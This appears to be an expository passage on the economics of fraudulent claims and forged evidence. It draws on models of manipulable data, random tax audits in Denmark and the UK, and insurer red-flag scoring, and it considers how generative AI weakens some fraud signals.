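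The pattern fits the theory, but there are other possible explanations. Insurers may pay less for sprains than for fractures because sprains tend to be milder. A spokesman for the American Insurance Association, whom Hays (2002) quotes in *Study*, denied any "conscious strategy to underpay" and said that serious injuries receive more generous compensation. He added that injuries "subject to fraud" receive less, which is close to what Crocker and Tennyson claim. Crocker conceded that some legitimate claimants receive too little. He compared them to careful 24-year-old men who pay high premiums because other men their age drive badly.

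The risk of bad-faith lawsuits limits how far a liability insurer can take this.

### Exaggeration that the payer can discount

If everyone exaggerates by $800, the insurer can subtract $800 from every claim and recover the true losses, so the claims are as informative as honest ones would be. But policyholders waste money on forgery, and none of them can afford to stop, because the insurer would treat an honest claim for $1,000 as a loss of $200.

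Now suppose half the policyholders refuse to forge and the other half add $800 to their claims. A claim for $1,000 may reflect a loss of $1,000 or $200. If the two are equally likely, the insurer's best guess is $600, which is $400 too low for the honest claimant and $400 too high for the forger. When forgers added only $80, the best guess was $960 and each error was $40.

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyses this problem for people who differ both in their "natural action" (what they would do if nobody were judging them) and in their gaming ability. As the stakes rise or manipulation gets easier, behaviour reveals more about gaming ability and less about what the observer wanted to know. Showing the same behaviour to additional observers can make it less informative for the existing ones. A shop that shares its refund scores with other shops might have this problem,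 because a clean score would then be more worth faking.

Claimants may differ in how well they can forge evidence or in how willing they are to lie. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) allows for both, with a falsification cost that can depend on gaming ability or on discomfort from lying. Image generators probably narrow the differences in skill, since anyone can type a prompt, but they don't make scrupulous people willing to lie. Easier forgery therefore won't lead everyone to exaggerate equally, which would be harmless.

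### Trusting evidence less than it deserves

In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), Frankel and Kartik ask how strongly a decision should depend on data that people can manipulate. Their forging cost has the same squared form as the one above. In their numerical example, natural actions and gaming ability vary equally and independently, and a naive payer starts by giving the data a weight of 1, so a claim one dollar higher brings one dollar more. People then game the rule, so the payer re-estimates how informative the data are and lowers the weight. People game the rule less in response, and the process settles at a weight of 0.68, which matches how informative the data then are.

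A payer that can commit does better with a weight of 0.59. People then manipulate less, so the data improve and would justify a weight of 0.74. The payer has to stay at 0.59 anyway, because people would respond to the higher weight with more forgery. Similarly, in the theory of audits, the auditor has to commit to keep checking even when the checks find nothing.

Commitment reduces the error only modestly. If ignoring the data altogether gives an average squared error of 1, Frankel and Kartik's formula gives an error of 0.32 at the weight of 0.68 and 0.29 at 0.59. If manipulation becomes ten times easier, the two weights fall to 0.20 and 0.16 and the errors rise to 0.80 and 0.77. Commitment still helps slightly, but using the data now removes less than a quarter of the error.

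Frankel and Kartik point out that competition makes even this hard to achieve, because a bank that deliberately underuses credit data puts itself at a disadvantage to its rivals. Their model also covers only payers that care about accuracy and use straight-line rules. They also suggest shifting weight towards data that people find harder to manipulate, which is easier to do. For example, a lender could rely more on the length of a borrower's credit history and less on how much of her credit she is using this month.

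### Tests that honest people have to strain to pass

Many payers make a yes-or-no decision and have no share *a* to adjust. *Test Design under Falsification* (Skreta and Perez-Richet, 2021) studies a test whose input the claimant can secretly falsify. In the simplest case, a claim is either good or bad. Forging raises a bad claimant's chance of approval from the rate for bad evidence to the rate for good evidence. He will forge if that increase, multiplied by the payout, exceeds the forging cost.

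With a payout of $40 and a forging cost of $25, the acceptance rates for good and bad claims can differ by at most 62.5 percentage points. If the payer would refuse everyone without evidence, its best test rejects all bad claims, but also rejects 37.5% of good ones solely to make forgery unprofitable. If the payer would pay everyone without evidence, as a shop might when 95% of claims are true, its best test accepts all good claims and 37.5% of bad ones.

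| Forging cost (payout of $40) | Good claims paid, if the payer would otherwise refuse everyone | Bad claims paid, if the payer would otherwise pay everyone |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| $10 | 25% | 75% |
| $0 | 0% | 100% |

When forging is free and nobody can observe it, the test gives the payer no useful information, so the payer acts as it would have without a test.

When there are more than two kinds of claimant, a payer can sometimes use forgery to its advantage. Suppose an agency offers a $100 grant and wants to fund the applicants who are at least adequate. Applicants are excellent (3 points), adequate (1 point) or unfit (−3 points), and each point of falsification costs them $20. If the agency sets the pass mark at 1, unfit applicants will spend $80 to fake their way up to it. If it sets the mark at 3, faking would cost them $120, which is more than the grant, so they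 give up. Adequate applicants are then the only ones who falsify evidence, spending $40 each to look excellent, and the agency funds exactly the people it wanted to fund.

Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in a later version of the paper, call this "productive falsification". Their best tests set a stricter standard than the payer needs, and approve some applicants below the true standard so that those applicants don't bother to forge. A shop tries something similar when it asks for three angles and a video though one photograph would do. But the method works only if forgery costs undeserving claimants more than the prize is worth. In the grant example, it fails once a point costs less than about $17, because an unfit applicant can then profitably fake a perfect score.

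The payer does better if it can observe how much forging goes on, even when it cannot tell which items are false. Skreta and Perez-Richet show that when claims are either good or bad, a well-designed test then gives the payer at least half of what it would gain from knowing the truth, even if making a bad claim look good takes no money or effort. The more the claimant forges, the more the payer discounts a good result, and the less that result is worth to him. This restrains a garage that submits hundreds of invoices, because forging would spoil its own credibility. A buyer with a claim for one cup has almost no effect on how far the shop trusts photographs, so she has no reason to hold back.

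Repeated testing does not remove the problem. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models an employer who keeps a worker on probation and cannot commit to future tests. Bad workers can pay to imitate good ones, and the need to deter imitation limits how intensively the employer can test at any moment.

### Contracts that tolerate forged evidence

Courts tolerate a surprising amount of false evidence, and prosecutors rarely charge anyone with perjury in a civil case. Sanchirico and Triantis argue in *Evidentiary Arbitrage* (2008; earlier version *Evidence Arbitrage*, 2004) that the parties to a contract might rationally want this tolerance. When a buyer and a seller sign, they want the seller to have a reason to perform, and they want to spend little on any lawsuit. They care whether the court discovers the truth only so far as it helps with these aims.

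In their example, a buyer has either no evidence of a breach or a low, medium or high level of it. Each level costs her $1 to present if it is genuine and $2 if she forges it. One contract awards her just under $2 per level, so she would lose money by forging. Another awards just under $5 for high evidence and nothing for less. A buyer with medium evidence then spends $2 presenting it and $2 forging the third level, and wins. A buyer with low evidence would have to spend $5, which is more than the award, so she doesn't sue.

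With the probabilities Sanchirico and Triantis choose, both contracts give the seller the same incentive to perform. But low evidence is common even when the seller has performed, and the second contract keeps those cases out of court. If sellers breach one contract in ten, the parties spend an average of 29 cents per contract on evidence under the first and 21 cents under the second.

The saving depends on how often sellers breach. Sanchirico and Triantis also assume that the seller's cost of performing is spread evenly between zero and $2, which implies a breach in about one contract in three. At that rate the averages are 44 cents and 43 cents, and tolerating forgery saves almost nothing.

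Their argument depends on several conditions. Genuine evidence must cost something to present, since otherwise a contract that prevents forgery is free to enforce. Forging must cost more than presenting genuine evidence, but not so much that nobody would do it. Evidence of breach must sometimes arise even when the seller has performed. Some levels of evidence must also indicate a breach much more strongly than others, or concentrating damages on those levels won't save enough to cover the extra cost of forgery.

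Cheap fabrication undermines the second of these conditions. In the model, no award can exceed the cost of forging all the evidence it requires, because a buyer with no evidence would then forge all of it. If each forgery costs $2, a $40 award requires at least 20 pieces of evidence. If each costs one cent, the award requires at least 4,000, and an honest buyer would have to be able to present each genuine piece for less than a cent. A genuine photograph may even take more work than a forged one, since the honest buyer has to find the cup, light it and take the picture, while the cheat types a sentence. Once genuine evidence costs as much as forged evidence, an honest claimant has no cost advantage over a dishonest one.

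The argument can still hold for evidence that a generator doesn't make cheaper, such as an expert who must appear in person and answer questions. It fails for photographs, and Sanchirico and Triantis state the reason themselves: "Without costly evidence production there is no incentive." If every buyer can collect $100 whether or not the merchant performed, he has little reason to pack his cups well.

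## Danish income tax: what random audits found

Income tax returns have always been easy to falsify, because a filer only has to leave out a number. Tax authorities have therefore long dealt with easily faked evidence, as shops now do because of image generators, and some have let economists study their audits. Here the filer is the claimant, the return is the submitted evidence, and the tax authority is both verifier and payer.

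### The experiment

In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied an experiment on a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish filers. The tax agency chose half of them at random for a thorough audit and did not audit the rest. Because the split was random, any later difference between the halves that was larger than chance would produce must come from the audits. Few agencies allow such an experiment, since it means ignoring suspicious returns for a year.

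The following year the agency sent letters to some of the employees in both halves. It told some recipients that it would certainly audit their next return, and others that it would audit half the people in their group. The remaining employees received no letter.

Employers and banks send the Danish agency their own figures for wages, interest and much else, so a filer who understates her salary contradicts an outside record. Nobody sends in a figure for what a self-employed plumber earned. Kleven and colleagues found almost no evasion on income that someone else reports and a great deal on income that only the filer reports. Advani, Elming and Shaw (2019), in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, set some of the Danish results beside those of random audits in the UK:

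| Type of income | Share of income unreported, Denmark | Share of income unreported, UK | Filers who underreport it, Denmark | Filers who underreport it, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employment | 14.9% | 26.1% | 44.9% | 58.7% |
| Dividends | 2.3% | 5.2% | 2.2% | 10.5% |
| Employment | 1.1% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 28.5% |

The countries are not quite comparable, because the UK figures cover only the third of taxpayers who must file a return, who tend to have complicated affairs. The figures also include honest mistakes and leave out whatever the auditors missed. Auditors probably miss more in cash businesses than in salaries.

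People who choose self-employment may also differ from employees in how willing they are to cheat. But the second part of the Danish experiment suggests that the records matter too. An audit raised the income people reported the next year by a modest amount overall, and the whole increase came from income that only the filer reports. The letters had the same pattern of effects, and those promising a certain audit had a larger effect than those promising a 50% chance of one. Neither audits nor letters changed the income reported by employers and banks, where there was hardly any evasion to deter.

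So the stated chance of an audit affects behaviour, as the theory predicts. The experiment doesn't show how people would respond to a realistic chance, since no tax agency audits half of all employees. In the UK between 1999 and 2009, the yearly chance was about 2.8% for an audit aimed at suspicious returns and 0.04% for a random one. The maximum penalty was equal to the unpaid tax, on top of the tax itself. If forgery is free and audits are perfect, the deterrence condition then requires auditing half of all returns or, at the actual audit rates, a penalty of about 34 times the tax evaded. Yet auditors found no underreporting by about 41% of UK filers with self-employment income. Some of these people must be honest by inclination, overestimate the risk, or fear an audit for reasons the formula leaves out.

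### What the auditors looked at

A computer can quickly compare every filer's salary with the employer's figure. For self-employment income, an auditor has to find evidence. UK auditors first write to ask for information that supports the return, then telephone, and finally visit until they are satisfied. Random audits there took 5.3 months on average. In Uganda, a comprehensive audit typically involves three auditors who examine up to five years of a firm's records, usually on its premises. A plumber can leave a cash job off his return, but if he bought enough pipe for forty bathrooms and billed for twenty-five, he may not be able to explain the difference.

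In the UK, Advani and colleagues found that the existence of an outside record for a type of income did not predict whether a filer underreported it, but that those who underreported hid less when there was a record. This resembles the exaggeration in the theory of forged evidence, since a record makes large exaggerations harder without affecting small ones.

### How long the effect of an audit lasts

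The Danish experiment followed people for one year after the audit. Advani and colleagues followed UK filers for up to eight years, using a programme that randomly selected more than 53,000 returns. Audited filers reported more tax than comparable filers for at least five years. Over those five years, the extra tax came to about £1,230 per audited filer, or 1.5 times what the audits recovered. Random audits in the US had a similar effect, although the US authority tells people they were chosen at random and the UK authority does not. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) gives a higher estimate for later revenue in the US, at least three times the initial yield.

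Advani and colleagues argue that audits in the UK raise the income people later report mainly by giving the tax authority information, rather than by frightening people. Once an auditor has established the size of someone's pension, the authority will notice if next year's figure is lower. The extra pension income that people reported after an audit was still at about 80% of its peak six years later. Self-employment income varies from year to year, so an old figure is soon useless for checking a new one, and the extra self-employment income reported was close to zero three years after its peak. If fear were the main cause, the effect should fade at the same speed for every kind of income. Only people whose returns contained errors changed their behaviour, and they did so whether or not they paid a penalty.

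In Norway, audits rarely led to penalties. The tax authority audited every claim for "other deductions" above 50,000 kroner and about 10% of those between 5,000 and 50,000, chosen at random. Hebous, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties?*, report that 36% of the randomly audited filers had misreported and that fewer than 1% were fined. Those who had misreported still claimed less afterwards, by 12% in the first year and 5% in the fifth. Hebous and colleagues think many had misunderstood the rules and learned from the correction.

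Another Danish study, *Tax Audits* (Christiansen, 2024), separates these people from deliberate cheats. It uses over 17,000 random audits of the self-employed, in which tax officers had noted how serious the misreporting was. Over the next five years, filers who seemed to have made a mistake paid additional tax totalling 340% of the original correction. The lasting effect on those who seemed to have cheated on purpose was negligible. The sorting depends on the officers' judgement, so a cheat who convincingly pretends to be confused may be put in the wrong group. Even so, the large difference suggests that much of the long-run effect of audits comes from people who were not trying to deceive anyone.

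### Audits that leave people less honest

An audit can also lead people to evade more tax. In laboratory experiments, some do so just after an audit because they think another is unlikely to follow so soon. Economists call this the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers who sheltered in fresh craters because they believed no shell would land in the same place twice. Others may evade tax to win back the money the audit cost them.

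There was no sign that the random audits in the UK and Norway led people to report less income afterward, even among those whose returns passed. American audits aimed at suspicious returns sometimes did. *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Tax Noncompliance?* studied about 7,500 self-employed Americans. Those charged extra tax after an audit reported 64% more taxable income the next year than they otherwise would have, while those charged nothing reported about 15% less.

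The difference may come from who passes. Most people who pass a random audit had probably told the truth. When the authority audits only suspicious returns, those who pass probably include more undetected cheats, who have just learned that their method works. The estimate for these selective audits also depends on finding unaudited people who resemble the audited ones, which is harder than comparing randomly chosen groups.

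Cheap audits look especially risky. In the 1990s, the US tax authority conducted over 80% of its individual audits in person. By 2023, it conducted about 85% by post, at an average cost of $564, compared with $6,418 for an audit in person. In *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) compared self-employed people who had each kind of audit with similar people who had none. Among audits that began before the next return was due, those in person raised reported tax by an average of 42% over two years, while postal audits *lowered* it by 3% in the first year and 6% in the second. But postal audits that began after the next return was filed raised reported tax by 26% in the following year, and Beer and colleagues cannot say why the timing matters so much. They cite a survey in which most people who had undergone a postal audit said they had never been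 audited.

A shop that responds to forged photographs by asking for another photograph is doing something like a postal audit. If the shop accepts a second fake, the buyer learns that fakes also get past the closer check.

### Small claims from accounts that cost nothing to replace

These studies cover taxpayers, not buyers seeking an $8 refund for a cup. Taxpayers must file again next year under the same name, and the longest-lasting effects of audits depend on that. What an auditor learns about a pension is useful only while the tax authority can link it to the pensioner. If a buyer opens a new account, the shop can no longer connect them with what it learned from the old one.

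*One and Done or Repeat Inspections?* (Henning, Kotsogiannis and colleagues, 2025) found that a single audit in Uganda had no statistically significant effect on the value-added tax that firms declared, while firms audited several times declared about $100,000 more. The researchers could measure this only for firms that kept filing, since a firm that stops filing disappears from the records and the authority cannot audit it again. They also cite evidence that heavy audits drove some Ugandan firms to close. Dishonest buyers can disappear far more easily than firms with premises and staff, so if it takes repeated audits to change behaviour, a shop may never get to audit the same buyer twice.

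The shop is also more likely to correct mistakes than to deter deceit. Some buyers misunderstand a refund policy, and a polite correction might improve their later claims, as it seems to have done in Norway. But a buyer who uses an image generator to add a crack to a photo of an intact cup is lying. Christiansen's deliberate evaders barely responded to audits by a state that could fine them, so there is little reason to expect dishonest buyers to respond more to a shop that can only close their accounts.

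Audits can also cost more than they save when claims are small. The average UK random audit recovered £826, and the typical correction in Norway was worth about $1,200 in tax. If 5% of claims for an $8 cup are false, a perfect audit saves an average of 40 cents. If it also changed later behaviour as strongly as Boning and colleagues found for American taxpayers, it would save another $1.20, three times the initial amount. The total would be $1.60, for an audit that costs $10. Boning and colleagues found that an extra dollar spent on auditing Americans with below-median incomes brings in $5, but those audits concern much larger sums.

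Threatening letters are cheap enough to use for small claims, and a shop could easily print the threat on its refund form. But the Danish letters came from an agency that clearly could audit half of a chosen group and had just audited half of the whole sample, so recipients had reason to believe the threat. A shop that promised to inspect every second cup would have to spend $5 per claim on inspections, and buyers who talked to each other would soon notice if it broke the promise.

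The finding about outside records carries over much better because it doesn't depend on penalties or on the claimant coming back. A record can expose a false claim the first time someone makes it. But the record has to come from an outsider who knows the facts, as an employer knows what it paid, and no outsider knows whether the cup arrived whole.

### Measuring how many people cheat

Even when random audits deter nobody, they show how common cheating is. Audits of suspicious claims cannot do this, because they find cheats mainly where cheating was already expected. The UK authority runs its random programme partly for this reason. The audits found that 36% of returns understated the tax due and that another 11% contained errors that left no tax owing. Of the people who had underpaid, 60% owed £1,000 or less and together accounted for 9% of the missing tax, while the 4% who owed more than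 £10,000 accounted for over 42%.

The cost of estimating the share of false claims depends on the number of audits and hardly at all on the number of claims. If about 5% of claims are false, 456 random audits will usually put the estimate within two percentage points of the truth. At $10 each, they cost $4,560, whether the payer receives ten thousand claims a year or a million. A platform that refunds a million $8 cups would spend less than 0.1% of its payout on them. The payer also has a reason to keep auditing when almost every claim turns out to be true, which it would not have under the theory of audits, because it needs to know whether the share of false claims has started to rise.

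The share of audits that report a false claim is not yet the share of false claims. If *p* is the true share, *d* the detection probability and *a* the chance that an audit wrongly condemns a true claim, then

share reported false = p × d + (1 − p) × a

If 5% of claims are false, and audits catch 80% of those but also wrongly flag 5% of true claims, then audits report 8.75% of claims as false, and more than half of those are true. The payer can correct for this only if it knows how often audits catch false claims and how often they flag true ones. It could estimate both rates by mixing in claims whose truth it already knows, without telling the auditors which they are. If auditors only look at the photograph again, audits may report less fraud even as better image generators make it more common.

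Missing answers are harder to correct for. UK inspectors never examined about a third of the returns selected for random audit, mostly because they lacked staff. The share of all UK income taxpayers who had underpaid was 12% if those returns resembled the others, or 8% if they were all correct. A shop that asks a random sample of buyers to send back their cups will probably be missing a larger share of answers. Beer and colleagues note that 40% of Americans who receive a postal audit never respond. If 40% of the shop's sampled buyers did not respond and 5% of the others had lied, the true share of false claims could be anywhere from 3% to 43%.

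## A European motor insurer: scoring claims and investigating the suspicious ones

Random audits measure fraud well but can be an expensive way to stop it. At one large European motor insurer, about 8% of claims were false, the average payout was €1,284, and an investigation cost €280. Investigating a random claim would therefore save the insurer €103 on average, for a net loss of €177. To break even, the insurer has to find a group of claims of which at least 22% are false (280 ÷ 1,284).

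Insurers have tried to find such groups for decades. American insurers created *special investigation units* in the 1980s because car theft and false claims were a growing problem (Derrig, *Insurance Fraud*, 2002). Ordinary claims handlers settle most claims and pass the doubtful ones to the unit. In *Optimal Auditing with Scoring* (2009), Dionne, Giuliano and Picard worked out which claims the European insurer's handlers should pass on for investigation.

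### Turning red flags into a score

A *red flag* is a feature that is more common among false claims than among true ones. A claim can show several flags, so the insurer needs a way to combine them. Dionne and colleagues rank every combination by its *likelihood ratio*, the share of false claims showing it divided by the share of true claims showing it. The same ratio changed the odds for the photographs of broken cups.

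In an invented example, an insurer uses two flags. The assessor who inspects the car doubts the driver's story in 30% of false claims and 5% of true ones. An outside database raises an alert for 40% of false claims and 10% of true ones. If the two flags occur independently and 8% of all claims are false, the combinations rank like this:

| Flags showing | Share of false claims | Share of true claims | Likelihood ratio | Chance the claim is false |
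|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 42% | 85.5% | 0.5 | 4% |
| Database alert only | 28% | 9.5% | 2.9 | 20% |
| Assessor's doubt only | 18% | 4.5% | 4 | 26% |
| Both | 12% | 0.5% | 24 | 68% |

At the European insurer's costs, investigating the claims in the last two rows saves more than it costs. Dionne and colleagues proved that the best rule is always to investigate every claim above some threshold and pay every claim below it. The insurer may leave the decision to chance only for claims exactly at the threshold. The result still holds if the unit has a fixed budget.

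### A fixed rule that looks random to a cheat

Real insurers tend to investigate certain claims every time and pay the rest. This seems to contradict the theory of audits, in which Mookherjee and Png showed that the payer should usually decide at random whether to audit a claim.

Dionne and colleagues reconcile the two. The insurer's rule is fixed, but a cheat doesn't know which flags his claim will show. In the example, he cannot tell whether the assessor will believe him. If the insurer investigates claims in the last two rows of the table, the cheat faces a 30% chance of investigation, as he would if the insurer drew lots. The insurer gets the benefit of a random audit while investigating claims that are more likely to be false.

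A rule based on something the cheat controls has no such advantage. Muller and colleagues consider an insurer that audits only claims above a certain amount. This saves money at first, but the rule becomes very ineffective once policyholders or repair garages learn the approximate limit, because they can keep their claims below it.

A 30% chance of investigation deters some claimants more than others. In the model, people differ in the *moral cost* of fraud, meaning how much it would bother them to file a false claim. Some would hardly mind, while others would not do it for any sum the insurer is likely to pay. Suppose there is no fine, a driver is indifferent to risk, and his moral cost can be expressed in euros. With a 30% chance of investigation, a false claim for €1,284 brings him €899 on average, so he cheats only if his moral cost is lower than that. The full model also allows for fines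 and for people who dislike risk.

The insurer cannot observe anyone's moral cost, but it can deter more people from cheating by investigating more often. Dionne and colleagues show that their conclusions still hold if claimants have only a rough idea of the investigation rate and revise that idea when they hear what happened to other people's false claims.

### What the insurer could save

To apply the theory, Dionne and colleagues used theft and collision claims from the insurer's files. The special investigation unit had handled 857 of them and had found or suspected fraud in 673. For comparison, the researchers drew about 1,000 claims at random from those that nobody at the insurer had suspected. They excluded 55 that showed some sign of fraud on closer reading. The final comparison group combined the remaining 945 with the 184 investigated claims that had turned out to be clean.

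A statistical model then identified 13 flags that helped separate the two groups. Each flag is either present or absent, so there are 8,192 possible combinations. False claims made up 37% of the sample but only an estimated 8% of the insurer's whole business, so Dionne and colleagues adjusted the sample to match the lower share.

The best rule investigates 9.23% of claims. On 500,000 claims, roughly what the insurer received in a year, it works out like this:

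| | False claims | True claims |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 40,000 | 460,000 |
| Investigated | 26,700 (67%) | 19,500 (4%) |
| Paid without investigation | 13,300 | 440,500 |

The unit would carry out about 46,150 investigations at a cost of €12.9 million and stop 26,700 false claims that would have cost €34.3 million. The net saving would be about €21 million, or 41% of the €51 million that false claims would cost without investigations. Investigating the same number of claims at random would find only about 3,700 false ones and lose €8 million.

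Of the investigated claims, 57.8% would be false (the hit rate). The other 19,500 would be false alarms. In the model, investigators always reach the right answer, so the drivers behind these claims eventually get their money, but the calculation leaves out the harm of the delay and of being treated as a suspect.

The €21 million probably overstates what the insurer would gain by adopting the rule. It compares the rule with no investigations at all, although the insurer already had a special unit. It also counts suspected fraud as proven, and some of those 673 claimants may have been honest. Also, few insurers may be willing to investigate so often. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (Goldar, Sandve and Jullum, 2026) reports that handlers at Fremtind, a large Norwegian insurer, settle 99.9% of claims without an investigation, though Fremtind thinks its staff could realistically review the most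 suspicious 2% to 6%.

The insurer can do better than a single threshold by setting a different one for each group. Among drivers who had only third-party insurance, 10% of claims were false, compared with 5.8% among drivers who had fuller cover and whose cars matched their incomes. The best rule therefore investigates claims from the first group at a lower level of suspicion. This saves money, but it makes an honest driver with third-party insurance more likely to be investigated because other drivers with the same cover cheat more often. Dionne and colleagues note that laws against discrimination may stop insurers from basing premiums or cover on a policyholder's type, and similar objections could apply to investigations.

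### Investigations that should lose money

At the threshold of the €21 million rule, the likelihood ratio is 3.2. Since 8% of all claims are false, about 22% of claims at the threshold are false, and at that share an investigation just breaks even. The rule sets the threshold at the break-even point because this version of the calculation leaves out deterrence, treating the number of cheats as fixed however often the insurer investigates.

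If investigations also discourage cheating, the insurer should investigate more claims. In the two-flag example, 20% of the claims with only a database alert are false, slightly too few for investigations to pay for themselves. About 110 of every 1,000 claims are in this group. Investigating them all would cost €30,700 and save €28,800, a loss of roughly €2,000.

But it would also raise a cheat's chance of being investigated from 30% to 58% and reduce his average gain from €899 to €539. Drivers whose moral cost lies between those two figures would stop cheating. Of the 1,000 claims, 80 are false, and the insurer would more than recover the €2,000 if three of the drivers filing them stopped.

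Dionne and colleagues prove that the best rule includes some investigations that lose money, provided that neighbouring combinations of flags are close enough in how suspicious they are. The insurer has to commit to the rule, because it could save money by skipping any one of these investigations. This is a reason not to run the investigation unit as a profit centre, judged on the money it recovers minus what it spends. Its manager would drop the loss-making cases, which would improve the unit's accounts but leave the insurer paying more false claims.

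Paying investigators a fixed bonus for every cheat they catch causes a similar problem. They would concentrate on the groups with the highest hit rates and neglect the others, even those where investigations deter a lot of fraud. Dionne and colleagues suggest paying more per cheat where cheats are harder to find. If investigators find fraud in 60% of cases in one group and 30% in another, a bonus of €100 in the first and €200 in the second gives them an average of €60 per case in both, so they have no financial reason to prefer either group.

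### Flags that a cheat can switch off

Some flags depend on things the claimant writes or submits, so a skilled cheat may be able to keep them from appearing. Dionne and colleagues extend their model to cheats who differ in this ability. If the flags are independent and everyone is equally able to suppress them, a flag remains informative as long as

**(1 − share of cheats able to suppress it) × its rate among false claims > its rate among true claims**

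Take a flag that normally appears on 40% of false claims and 5% of true ones:

| Cheats able to suppress the flag | False claims that still show it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 8 |
| 60% | 16% | 3.2 |
| 80% | 8% | 1.6 |
| 87.5% | 5% | 1 |

The flag is no longer evidence of fraud once more than 87.5% of cheats can suppress it. If an insurer then treated the flag as a sign of honesty, cheats would stop suppressing it, so the insurer could not gain for long.

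The flag becomes much less useful well before that point. When 8% of claims are false, a ratio below about 3.2 does not justify an investigation on its own. A handler with only this flag to go on should therefore stop investigating once about 60% of cheats can suppress it. The flag can still help in combination with others.

Dionne and colleagues wrote long before image generators and chatbots, but these tools now threaten the reliability of several of their 13 flags. The weight in the table shows how strongly each flag counted towards fraud in their statistical model when the other flags stayed the same.

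| Flag | Weight | Can generative AI suppress it? |
|---|---|---|
| Alert from an expert | 1.64 | Only if the expert relies on pictures or documents |
| Alert from an outside organisation | 1.41 | No |
| Falsified documents or duplicated bills | 1.22 | Yes, if handlers judge them by appearance |
| Long gap between buying the car and insuring it | 0.67 | No |
| Harassment to get a quick settlement | 0.62 | Partly, by writing politer messages |
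| Reluctance to provide original documents | 0.61 | Yes, if the insurer accepts scans |
| Changes to the initial claim | 0.57 | Yes, by keeping the story consistent |
| Cover taken out suspiciously recently | 0.45 | No |
| Unclear description of the accident | 0.36 | Yes |
| Unusually frequent accidents | 0.24 | No |
| Backdated contract | 0.21 | No |
| Claim made by someone other than the policyholder | 0.20 | No |
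| Delay in filing the claim | 0.18 | No |

A patient cheat can avoid some of the flags marked "no" by waiting several months after buying a policy, or by filing promptly. This has always been possible, and a chatbot doesn't reduce the time or premiums it takes.

The flag for falsified documents has the third-highest weight, and better forgeries would weaken it more than any other flag. It has only ever covered forgeries that somebody recognised. A generator can also produce a new invoice for every claim, so a cheat doesn't need to submit the same bill twice.

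Unclear descriptions are more complicated because honest drivers use chatbots too. Suppose 20% of false claims and 10% of true ones used to contain a muddled account, and chatbots halve both figures. The likelihood ratio is still 2, so a muddled account is as strong a sign of fraud as before, but the insurer sees half as many. The flag becomes weaker evidence only if chatbots remove it from a larger share of false claims than of true ones. Cheats have a stronger motive to use them, though honest drivers who write badly may also want the help.

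Better forgeries could be costly for the European insurer. Suppose half the cheats its best rule would catch learned to hide their flags, and the insurer kept the same threshold. The unit would stop about 13,300 false claims instead of 26,700, and the saving would fall from €21 million to €8 million.

Records the insurer already holds are harder to suppress. Goldar and colleagues trained models on claims that private customers made to Fremtind between 2020 and 2025, to find those the insurer had refused and reported as suspected money laundering. The models used only information available when a customer registered a claim. The customer's insurance products, past claims and premiums, together with details of the new claim, made up 85% of what the best model used to tell investigated claims from the rest. The most suspicious 2% to 6% of claims contained about 65% of the laundering cases, compared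 with about 4% for a random selection.

A forged photograph changes hardly any of those records, although a claimant can still choose what to say about the new loss. The 85% figure measures what helped the model on past claims, not how well the model would perform against people who knew which records it used.

In one Fremtind case, a customer claimed about $90,000 for goods stolen in a burglary. Investigators found that identical items had been reported stolen before and that several of the goods had been advertised for sale online. A locksmith examined the door and concluded that someone had faked the damage. The customer had no purchase documents for most of the goods, said many were gifts, and would not let the insurer contact the friends and relatives who had supposedly given them. Today he could generate a convincing receipt for each item, which would remove one reason for suspicion,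 but the earlier theft report and the locksmith's inspection would still count against him.

### Scores that learn only from detected fraud

An insurer usually builds its score from past investigations, and this creates a problem even if no claimant manipulates anything. A false claim that nobody suspects is recorded as true, and the model then learns that similar claims are safe.

In the European insurer's control group, 55 of about 1,000 claims that nobody had suspected turned out to contain some indication of fraud. Derrig cites a study of Spanish car insurance that put undiscovered fraud at nearly 5%. Dionne and colleagues left out the 55 claims, which made their two groups cleaner but also removed the false claims that the insurer's staff were worst at noticing. The rule would catch 67% of false claims if they all resembled the ones that handlers already suspected. It would probably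 catch fewer of those that drew less suspicion.

The labels on investigated claims are also imperfect. Derrig describes four people assessing the same injury claims from Massachusetts. Each marked between 5% and 10% of the claims as suspected fraud, but no claim was suspected by all four. A model trained on such judgements partly learns what investigators find suspicious. Goldar and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness at Fremtind. They found no public court record of a money-laundering prosecution in any of the reported cases.

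Training only on investigated claims causes a different error, because fraud is far more common among them than among incoming claims. In *Selection Bias and Auditing Policies for Insurance Claims*, Pinquet, Ayuso and Guillen (2007) found that a model fitted only to audited claims overestimates the risk of fraud in new ones. They corrected this by modelling both the handlers' decision to audit and the fraud itself. The results came close to those from random auditing but varied with the claim characteristics included in the model.

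Investigating only the highest-scoring claims can also keep the score from improving. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that always investigates the claim with the highest predicted risk and then updates its model. Two features of a claim affected the chance of fraud equally, but the insurer initially believed that the first mattered twice as much. In every round it picked a claim with both features at their maximum, so it could learn how risky the two features were together but not how much each contributed. After 1,000 investigations, its estimates were still wrong.

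Revelas and colleagues' remedy is to choose which claims to investigate at random, with riskier claims more likely to be chosen. An insurer with ten claims and time for one investigation would usually pick one near the top of the list but occasionally one near the bottom. This version learned the correct weights in the simulations, but they have not proved that it always will. They add that testing it on real claims would be difficult, because a fair test needs a set of claims that somebody has already selected at random and investigated.

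This learning is more urgent when evidence is easy to forge. *Inductive inference of gradient-boosted decision trees on graphs for insurance fraud detection* (2025) notes that fraudsters keep changing tactics, so models trained on old cases quickly become obsolete. An insurer that investigates only flagged claims may not notice when this happens. If half the cheats whom the European insurer would have caught avoided being flagged, the hit rate would fall from 58% to 41%. The investigation unit could not distinguish this from half of *all* cheats becoming honest, which would lower the hit rate by the same amount.

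A random sample of the claims that the insurer would otherwise pay without investigation can tell them apart:

| | Hit rate among flagged claims | False claims among unflagged ones |
|---|---|---|
| Original situation | 58% | 2.9% |
| Half the detectable cheats hide their flags | 41% | 5.7% |
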